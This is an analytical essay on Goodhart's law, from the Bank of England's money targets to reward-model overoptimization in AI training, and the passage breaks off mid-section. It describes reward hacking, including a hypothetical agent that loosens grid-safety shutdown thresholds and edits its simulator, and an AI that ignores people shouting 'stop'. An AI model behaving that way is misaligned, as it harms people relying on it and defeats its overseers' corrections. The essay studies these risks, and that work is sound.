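# Goodhart's law and the claim that every optimized proxy must fail

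## What did Goodhart say, and how did it become an argument that alignment must fail?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People invoke it wherever numerical targets affect behaviour, such as when a hospital told to shorten its average stay sends patients home too early and some of them come back as emergencies. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want, people also use the law to make a much stronger claim. They argue that any imperfect stand-in for what people want must fail once a system optimizes it hard enough, so an AI trained on such a stand-in will sooner or later go wrong.

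The true goal, G, is what the designers want, and the proxy, M, is the measurable stand-in for it. For the hospital, G is good treatment at a reasonable cost and M is a short stay. The discrepancy, M minus G, is the amount by which an option looks better than it is. Almost everyone accepts that discrepancies exist and that optimizing M can widen them. The dispute is over the claim that every optimized proxy must fail, and Goodhart did not use the word "must".

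### A remark about the money supply

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing about whether the demand for money, the amount people would hold, could be predicted from national income and interest rates. As Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997), he and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, found a fairly stable relationship in 1970. It held for narrow money, M1, and for broad money, £M3, which includes deposits that pay interest. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the finding as one argument for scrapping the direct credit controls that had bound the big banks more or less continuously since 1939, because adjusting interest rates ought to be enough if the relationship was stable. The new system began in 1971.

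Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of regime itself. Banks, now free to compete, paid such high rates on large deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably make money by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back into a bank. Each such loan increased £M3 without anybody spending more. The relationship for M1 stayed stable throughout. Such relationships were also breaking down in other countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

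At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart jokingly called this pattern a law. The law was that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the conference paper, describes Britain's experience with the 1971 system as troublesome and at times unhappy, and mentions the law as an aside.

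In *Goodhart's law*, a later reference entry, Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation". The years 1973 and 1974 brought an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property crash, any of which might have upset an equation estimated in calmer times. The entry contrasts the remark with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that relationships observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust their behaviour. The entry also lists the United Kingdom among the countries that had monetary targets in the early 1970s. According to Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, the government began publishing targets only in July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference, although *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the period, includes a table of objectives, some of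 them unpublished, that goes back to 1968. In the British case, then, the pressure came from officials who relied on a regularity when they redesigned a system, before there was a published target to pursue.

Although £M3 had failed as a basis for control, it still carried some information about prices. It surged and then fell before inflation did the same, and Goodhart reports that British monetarists took this as confirmation that broad money was the figure to watch.

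### How the hedge disappeared

Goodhart himself left out the words "tend to", as careless readers did. In the 1997 recollection, the law reads that whenever a government seeks to rely on such a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes almost the same unhedged sentence and gives the 1984 reprint as its source, but Goodhart's entry refers readers to that same reprint for the hedged version.

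The larger change happened outside economics. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about the history of accountability, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart had described a tendency in the relationship between two things, whereas Hoskin stated a rule about every measure that becomes a target. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence now usually quoted, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree: the more universities come to expect that result of their students, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This loss of information leaves open whether the students learn more or less than before.

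The writer Dan Davies thinks the popular wording is wrong. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, a post in the newsletter Back of Mind, Davies argues that Goodhart was talking about intermediate indicators, which officials target because they seem to move with what the officials care about. (Davies names the monetary base as the indicator that failed; by Goodhart's account it was £M3.) A thermostat targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. In a second post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that a vaccination programme can aim to cut smallpox cases without spoiling the case count. Davies also argues that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets as such, because he was one of the international advisers on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting.

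The New Zealand claim is roughly right, though it somewhat overstates Goodhart's role in the drafting. *The Political Economy of Inflation Targets* (Goodhart and Freedman, 2010) cites historians who wrote that aspects of the reforms "were run past" Goodhart and two other economists. *An expert weighed in on Reserve Bank reform* (Croaking Cassandra, 2019), a blog post by a former manager at the New Zealand central bank, reports that Goodhart wrote a six-page commentary for the bank's board in March 1987 and gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in support of the bill two years later. The commentary differed a good deal from the eventual law. Surprisingly, given Goodhart's reputation, it proposed that senior staff receive part of their pay as options that would pay off if the bank met its inflation target, so Goodhart did not believe that a number becomes useless as soon as someone has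 a reason to hit it.

Davies's distinction is harder to maintain than the examples suggest. As a reader replied under the second post, smallpox counts include only the cases that doctors detect and report, and a health service could lower the figure by testing less. Inflation is also measured indirectly. Goodhart (2016), in *Monetary Regimes*, remarks that "no single index is perfect" and asks whether policy was sound in the years before 2008, when consumer prices rose slowly while house prices soared. Since nearly every measure is indirect, it is more useful to ask how closely a measure tracks the goal and how easily someone can change it without advancing the goal. The same reader said it would be a mistake to let a central bank compile the inflation figures on which others judge it. An imperfect index stays usable largely because the people who answer for it cannot easily change it except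 by the intended means.

### Why a reward model is a proxy

Davies's narrower version of the law offers AI developers no shelter, because the measure they most often optimize is an intermediate indicator on anyone's definition. A language model that has only learned to predict text will answer a question in all sorts of ways, many of them useless. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful and honest answer, so developers collect judgments. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or another AI model, picks the better one. A large collection of such picks becomes the training data for a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. That number is M. Training usually fits the scores to the picks through this rule:

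P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M(A) − M(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Developers then use the scores to get higher-scoring answers from the language model. The simplest method, best-of-n, is to draw n answers, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, over many rounds. Because this can change the model a lot, developers often subtract from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. A larger n, more rounds or a weaker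 penalty increases the optimization pressure.

The scores can diverge from G in several ways. A rater in a hurry may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the reward model will learn that preference along with the sensible ones. The raters' picks also cover only a small fraction of the answers a model could give, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score the rest. Optimization makes this second problem worse, because answers that score higher than any the raters saw are likely to be unlike the ones they saw. A language model in training also influences its score more directly than a central bank influences its price index, because it writes the text that the reward model scores.

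### The argument for doom

Put together, these facts suggest an argument that alignment by reward model cannot work:

1. Every reward model is imperfect, so for some outputs M differs from G.
2. Training selects for M, because G is not available to select for.
3. More capable systems optimize harder: they search more options and find better ones by the light of M.
4. Hard enough optimization eventually exploits any imperfection.
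5. Therefore a capable enough system, trained on a reward model, fails.

The first two premises are close to plain description. The third is open to quibbles, since a developer may choose to limit the search, but it is reasonable as a statement about what greater capability makes possible. The argument depends on the fourth, the only premise that turns a risk into a certainty. People state parts of the argument more often than the whole, although a 2025 paper by Maier and colleagues argues for limiting optimization on similar premises.

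The best-known source for the fourth premise is Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It opens with an auction in which an item is worth ten dollars to every bidder, and each bids ten dollars plus or minus a random error. No bidder is biased, yet the winner has probably bid too much, because the highest bid tends to be one with an upward error. The same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. Yudkowsky imagines five actions that are each worth 10, with estimates that are typically off by 2, and another five that are each worth −20, with estimates that are typically off by 100. The highest of the five less accurate estimates will average about 96, and an agent that trusts its estimates will choose one of the bad actions roughly nine times in ten.

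Goodhart's Curse is this effect applied to an AI's goals. A system that searches for high M will tend to pick options where M exceeds G, even without malice, because overestimation is one way a score can be high. The wider the search, the more overestimates there are to find. In the example above, the damage is severe because the worst actions have the largest errors. If all ten estimates had been equally noisy, picking the highest would have favoured the good actions.

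An obvious repair would have the AI treat M as uncertain evidence about G and avoid options where the evidence is thin. Yudkowsky answers that designers must still specify what the AI is gathering evidence about, and that this formal target can itself differ from G. Learning improves the AI's estimate of the formal target without correcting any difference between that target and G. Suppose a rule defines human values by reference to the human brain. An AI that knows little about brains has reason to listen when people shout "stop". Once it has examined a brain in detail and concluded that the rule, as written, implies giving everybody heroin, it learns nothing new from the shouting.

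However, the article does not assert premise 4 as a universal truth. It says powerful optimization is "strongly liable" to blow up errors, and concedes that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. It even includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, who later published a taxonomy of Goodhart effects with David Manheim. In it, M and G follow a joint bell-curve distribution with a positive correlation. The option with the highest M will have a G less extreme than its M, but choosing it is still the best available way to get a high G, and the result will probably be very good. G keeps improving no matter how hard one selects for M, even though M is an imperfect proxy.

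In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", on which effective optimization of a proxy makes results on the actual goal worse, often much worse than if nobody had optimized at all. The model for this is overfitting. An engineer who wants a program to label new images correctly has to train it on old ones. At first performance improves on both. Once the program has learned what the two sets have in common, its performance on the new images levels off and often declines, while its training score keeps rising. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that Yudkowsky's account is incomplete. Selection for overestimates explains why the gap between M and G widens, but a widening gap does not by itself lower G.

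One limit of Sohl-Dickstein's version weakens the argument for doom. In a small demonstration, three models fit a curve to the same ten data points. The model with four adjustable parameters can't fit every point, so it produces a smooth approximation. The model with ten parameters fits every point but swings wildly in between, so its predictions there are terrible. The model with 10,000 parameters fits every point and stays smooth. The harm was greatest at a middling level of capacity, and a far more powerful model avoided it. Sohl-Dickstein is not reassured about the world at large, and attributes most of their own fears about AI to the strong version. Still, the demonstration shows that premise 3 does not lead to premise 4 as directly as the numbered list implies.

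### Four meanings of "fail"

In both Garrabrant's bell curves and Sohl-Dickstein's wild curve, the proxy scores higher than the goal, but the two cases have almost nothing else in common. The word "fail" in the conclusion covers both. Suppose M and G both start at 50 on a common scale and training pushes M to 90. At least four things could have happened to G.

| Sense of "fail" | What happens to the goal | Example, with M rising from 50 to 90 |
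|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | It improves, but less than the proxy suggests | G climbs to 70 and is still climbing |
| Plateau | It stops improving while the proxy goes on rising | G reaches 70 and stays there |
| Decline | It falls from its peak | G reaches 70, then drops to 60 |
| Net harm | It ends below where it started | G ends at 40 |

Selecting among noisy estimates usually produces a shortfall, which a developer can accept because a model that improves by 20 points is worth having even if its score indicated a gain of 40. Decline is a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues looked for it by training language models against reward models and tracking a separate stand-in for the true goal. Decline leaves the developer better off than at the start, but worse off than if they had stopped earlier. Only net harm makes the optimization a mistake from the beginning, and the argument for doom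 requires large-scale net harm in every case. Yudkowsky's auction supports a shortfall, but the outcome in the bottom row of the table requires further assumptions about where the errors lie and how large they can grow.

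## Must an imperfect proxy fail if it is optimized hard enough?

The strong reading of Goodhart's law is that every imperfect proxy must fail if it is optimized hard enough. Whether that is true depends on how the proxy diverges from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and they call only the mildest one unavoidable.

The regressional mechanism is the selection for lucky errors seen in Yudkowsky's auction, and it produces a shortfall. In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a good guide to wind damage on ordinary days but a poor one in a hurricane. The effect on G depends on the new relationship and can range from a shortfall to net harm.

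The causal mechanism begins with an intervention. If a teacher alters the marks in the register, M rises while G stays where it was, which is a plateau. Less obviously, a developer might use wind-speed data to site windmills and then build so many that they slow the wind. The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own aims. In a story from colonial India that may be a legend, British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before, which is a net harm.

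### A proxy that cannot fail badly

Suppose that M is never more than e away from G, for any option whatever. Let x be the option with the highest M and y the option with the highest G. Then

G(x) ≥ M(x) − e ≥ M(y) − e ≥ G(y) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because M and G are always within e of each other, and the middle step holds because x has the highest M. Maximizing the proxy therefore gives a value of G at most 2e below the best possible. If G runs from 0 to 100 and e is 1, that is a gap of at most two points. More optimization can't widen the gap, because x already has the highest possible M. So the strong reading is false as a claim about every imperfect proxy.

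Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that nobody can supply e for a reward model, because nothing limits its error on text unlike anything the raters saw. The dispute is then about whether the accuracy that developers measured on familiar answers generalizes to the answers that optimization finds, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

### One response in 10,000

Suppose the true values of a language model's responses follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every response exactly right, except for one in 10,000 that has a quirk earning it a score of 20 when its true value is 0. Across all responses, the correlation between the score M and the true value G is 0.98, far higher than anyone should expect from a real reward model.

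Suppose the developer uses best-of-n. The chance that none of the n responses has the quirk is 0.9999 to the power n. If none does, the developer gets the best of n correctly scored responses, and otherwise gets a response worth 0. The middle column of the table gives the expected true value, and the right-hand column gives it for a different reward model, whose errors follow a bell curve as wide as the goal's.

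| Responses drawn (n) | True value with the rare quirk | True value with bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

With the quirk, the true value peaks at around n = 1,000 and then falls back to the average of an unselected response. The decline stops short of net harm only because the quirky responses are worth 0. If they were worth −10, the expected value would still be about 2 at n = 1,000 but would fall to about −4.9 at n = 10,000.

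The second reward model is much less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.71. Yet G keeps rising, as in Garrabrant's bell-curve example. It rises at half the proxy's rate because, on average, half of any high score comes from G. A developer who compared the two models on a few hundred random responses would almost certainly pick the first, even though the second leads to a higher G under heavy optimization.

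### What the tails decide

The two reward models differ in the tail of the discrepancy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, and light-tailed otherwise. When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so that good and bad options are equally prone to error, the effect of hard selection depends mainly on these tails. If the chance of a large overestimate shrinks faster than exponentially with its size, G keeps climbing towards the highest values available as selection gets harder. If the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, G eventually falls back to its unselected average.

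A very high score requires very high quality, a very large error, or some of each. If quality and error follow bell curves, two moderately high values are much more likely than one enormous one, so the top scorers tend to have some of each. If the distributions have heavy tails, a single enormous value is more likely, and when the error has the heavier tail, that value is nearly always the error.

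El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases between these extremes. In the first two, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the borderline case, G reaches a plateau. This plateau can be high. With an average error of 0.01, G levels off at about 0.99. If the errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, G rises and then drops sharply back to its average. When both the goal and the errors follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, M becomes an almost perfect guide among the highest-scoring options. In one example where the errors have the heavier tail, G starts to decline only when users select roughly the best option in four million. So a proxy that must fail under enough optimization may still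 work well at every level of optimization its users reach.

In the bell-curve case, the correlation between M and G among the finalists, the options that survive selection, shrinks towards zero as selection tightens. Their scores are all nearly the same, so the remaining differences are a poor guide to quality. But their average G keeps rising, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this "benign". The strong reading is false in this case, though Strathern's sentence is true because the measure no longer distinguishes between the finalists, much like the upper-second-class degree in Strathern's example.

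Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other. If the goal has variance a, the discrepancy has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal grows as (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) times the proxy threshold. With equal variances and no covariance, this fraction is 1/2, as in the table. It is negative only if c is below −a. In that case the proxy M and the goal G are negatively correlated from the start, so nobody would have picked M as a proxy.

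Outside the bell-curve family, dependence between the goal and the errors can do much more damage. Suppose the goal follows a standard bell curve and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent of the goal, G rises at a fifth of the proxy's rate however hard one selects. Now remove the errors from every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1. This makes the proxy more accurate, but G now levels off at 1, because almost every very high score belongs to an option with a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error. G's steady rise in the first case depended on the best options being overestimated as often as the rest.

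Optimizing a proxy can cause net harm only if its errors depend in some way on the goal. If the errors are independent of the goal, a better option always has at least as good a chance of reaching a given score as a worse one, so selecting for high scores cannot push G below its starting average. For G to fall below that average, the worst options must have the largest overestimates, as they did in Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the tail of the discrepancy is heavier for worse options, G can fall without bound, even though the errors average zero at every level of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which G sinks to its minimum, and sinks faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail does not by itself determine whether optimization causes harm.

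Dependence of this kind is easy to produce. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. Their proxy underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The simulation shows how a feedback loop can ruin a proxy that looked sound, though they don't offer it as evidence about real recommender systems.

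### The best case for the strong reading

Three theoretical results go further and derive failure from general conditions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up a limited resource. A robot that maximizes its objective leaves none of that resource for the omitted features and drives them to their minimum.

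Their example is a recommender system with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives 5 on each, for a total of 20. If no feature can drop below zero, a system that pursues only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.

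In their main theorem, the true value eventually falls below any given level. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable, that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, and that the proxy never changes. The philosopher Sven Neth finds these conditions unsatisfactory. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the world contains happiness and beauty, and the optimizer counts only happiness. If both start at 2, the optimizer produces happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, slightly better than the original total of 4. If both start at 3, the same proxy does net harm. The theorem guarantees harm only where beauty could fall much further, and it doesn't apply to any scale of value that has a worst possible point.

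Neth proposes a more plausible condition, which is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any feasible world in which it is at its minimum would be worse than today's. For instance, a university department that maximizes its number of publications might gain by letting their average significance slip a little, but no number of worthless papers would leave it better off than it is now. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy does net harm. This conclusion still depends on the optimizer being able to reduce the omitted feature to its minimum while raising the features it counts. In practice, many of the things people value are linked, so it may be hard to increase several of them without increasing the others too.

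*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change that raises its expected value ever lowers the expected value of the goal. For a robot that can clean three rooms of equal worth, a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

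No such simplification is safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose the proxy and the goal agree that plan A is best and plan C worst, but the goal puts plan B 70 per cent of the way up from C to A and the proxy puts it only 50 per cent of the way. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A, and otherwise C, then beats B on the proxy but loses to it on the goal. A policy is a rule for acting, and Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose from all such randomized policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the goal does or be useless because the proxy or the goal treats all policies as equal. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, under a certain condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected that condition, which is now that the behaviours on the list must not all lie along a single line.

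The theorem concerns a very demanding property, since a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever reach them. A proxy that is always within e of the goal can be hackable too, though its user loses at most 2e. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to what the argument for doom requires. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the goal is hackable only if optimizing it fully leaves G lower than it was under the starting policy. The theorem about randomized policies does not establish that kind of net harm.

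*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving the strong reading. It considers an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Most conceivable outcomes are far worse than the present, so a capable agent with an arbitrary reward is a disaster, whereas an untrained robot would just fall over. To keep the agent safe, the reward must contain roughly at least the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list. The designer has to list more than one because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unreachable. For an agent that writes the software for a power grid, the paper suggests terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. With a reward that contains less information,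 such as one for few outages and passed simulation tests, the agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then edit the simulator.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. The second assumption rules out generalization, which is the purpose of a reward model. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into clusters of equal value, but argue that this is unlikely to help much. Their argument also assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none of them. A broad cluster such as "the lights stay on" would surely be reachable by some route even when most of its members are not, and the designer would then need a much shorter list.

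They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, there is a proxy that improves on the starting point when optimized to some limited degree. So even in their model, an imperfect reward can do some good if the agent does not pursue it too hard.

### From unknown tails to a limit on optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply the tail results to general-purpose AI. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the network is finite, the data are only a sample and the search for the best settings is incomplete. The objective also never captures everything the developer wants, so a discrepancy is certain. How dangerous it is depends on its tail, which nobody can know because nobody can write G down as a formula. To avoid the strong regime,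 in which further optimization lowers G, they hold that the discrepancy would need a thinner tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so they call the strong regime "a plausible default".

Not knowing the shape of the error's tail removes a guarantee of safety, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. Having many unconstrained dimensions isn't evidence of that either, because the sum of many independent light-tailed errors is itself light-tailed. Heavy tails require something more, such as errors that compound or a feedback loop like the one in the recommender simulation. Maier and colleagues also set a stricter condition than is mathematically necessary. Independent, normally distributed errors with twice the goal's spread have a fatter tail than the goal, yet G keeps rising.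 Even a decline in G would not be enough for the argument for doom, which requires net harm.

Their worry about not knowing is still sound. A test on 1,000 random responses would miss the one-in-10,000 quirk about nine times in ten, while a developer who picked the best of 100,000 would almost always run into it. If nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and passing it might be irreversible, there is good reason to stop early whether or not the strong regime is the default. Maier and colleagues do recommend a principled limit on optimization, which developers could impose by ending training with a safety margin or by restricting a model's capacity. They do not conclude that alignment is impossible, and a limit would make little sense if imperfect proxies were useless from the start.

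Nearly all these results hold the proxy fixed and increase the pressure on it, but in practice both change. At any level of capability, a proxy can have some error and still be good enough, because the system can't yet separate the things that people value together. A weak model may be unable to write an answer that pleases a rater without also being fairly helpful, so a crude reward model is good enough. A stronger model can write the pleasing answer without the help, so the reward model must be more accurate. But the methods for learning what people want also improve, partly because more capable models make better judges. If reward models improve fast enough to keep their error tolerable, each will be good enough for the system that developers train on it, even though every one of them would fail if developers froze it and kept optimizing.

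## What happens when AI systems are trained against imperfect rewards?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized a language model's answers increasingly hard against each of several frozen reward models and measured the effect on the true goal. Normally nobody can measure this, because it would take a huge number of human judgments at every stage. They used a larger reward model in place of people and defined its score, the gold reward, as G.

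### A frozen reward model

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair counted as better. The researchers collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to track the results.

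One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris. From the first answer to the second, the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers, which was about potholes, had a gold reward of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold reward rose smoothly, peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept climbing, which is a decline in the terms used above.

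The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4 and the best of 60,000 a d of about 3.2. If the original model's average gold reward counts as zero, these formulas fit the results:

| Method | Gold reward | Peaks at | Height of peak | Back to zero at |
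|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | d = a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | d = e^(a/b) |

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods and proxies. Each curve peaks where its slope reaches zero. The slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b − b·log d for reinforcement learning.

Past the last column, the gold reward eventually falls below zero, which means optimization has done net harm. For best-of-n, this happens at twice the distance d of the peak, but d grows very slowly with n. If the gold reward peaked at n = 1,000, it would return to zero at about n = 50 billion, which is far too many samples to be practical. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so on the fitted curve net harm would begin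 after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold reward well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

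Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, as the proxy grew, b shrank and a stayed about the same, which makes the peak later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times had no effect on it.

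Gao and colleagues compared a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. One might expect the larger model to reach the breaking point sooner, because the third premise of the argument for doom is that more capable systems optimize harder. The result is weak evidence against that premise, because the study tested only two sizes and neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

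### What the decline rules out

If the goal and the proxy's errors had followed independent bell curves, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy's score, as in Garrabrant's example. So either the errors had a different distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or the relationship between the proxy and the goal changed during optimization.

Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the decline. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training data. The proxy then scores longer answers higher, and optimization produces answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. They had seen such overlong answers in other experiments. However, the shape of the curve alone does not establish which explanation is right.

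The gold reward is itself a model's output, which limits what the study can show about people. If raters pick answers that only look good, a gold model trained on their picks will reward such answers too, and they will count as successes in the experiment. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of networks, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

Keeping the proxy fixed made the experiment clean but unlike good practice, in which developers collect new judgments on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what retraining might achieve if a developer covered the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and a and b stayed the same. Adding up the stages gives a gold reward of d(a − b·log d + b·log k), so the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. They did not test this formula, and they expect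 it to break down when the stages become very short.

The curves are fits over a limited range, so they also don't prove that G eventually falls without limit, although both formulas have that property. An answer of limited length can take only finitely many forms, so the gold reward has a minimum and the true curve must eventually level off.

### How far more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and test it with much larger models. In their formula, M stands for the number of comparisons, not the proxy.

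They begin with a simplified model in which the true values of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a bell curve is, on average, no more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so no training method can extract a larger gain from those comparisons. A separate limit applies to optimization: a system whose KL divergence from the original is K can't gain more than σ√(2K). The smaller of these limits is the one that binds. (The full formula also includes a factor for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt.)

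Once K passes roughly log M, the data can support little further improvement. In the simplified model, the expected value of G levels off, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true values given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected value of G. Real reward models are not ideal estimates, so a developer who continues past that point risks a decline.

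Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n. This peak grew almost linearly with √(log M), which accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. When they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, √(log M) still accounted for about 95 per cent.

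Growth of this kind is very slow. On the fitted curve, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would require increasing the number to about 1.2 billion. The curve's exact shape is uncertain, because for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. On that curve, the second improvement would require 150 million comparisons, still far more than anyone could collect from human raters at reasonable cost.

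The safe amount of optimization also grows with the data, but slowly. If K should increase by the same amount as log M, ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to the permitted divergence, whether the developer starts with a thousand or a million. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with log n, so the number of candidates could still increase roughly in proportion to the data. Aouad and colleagues did not test the rule on human preferences, or on a language model that they trained against the proxy.

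### Running into a fence

Neither study measures how often optimizing a proxy leads to a decline. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a corner, sometimes along the edge of a cliff. They drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and blended them in different proportions to get a series of proxies, from nearly perfect to nearly useless. In worlds this small, a computer can work out the agent's behaviour at every level of optimization pressure.

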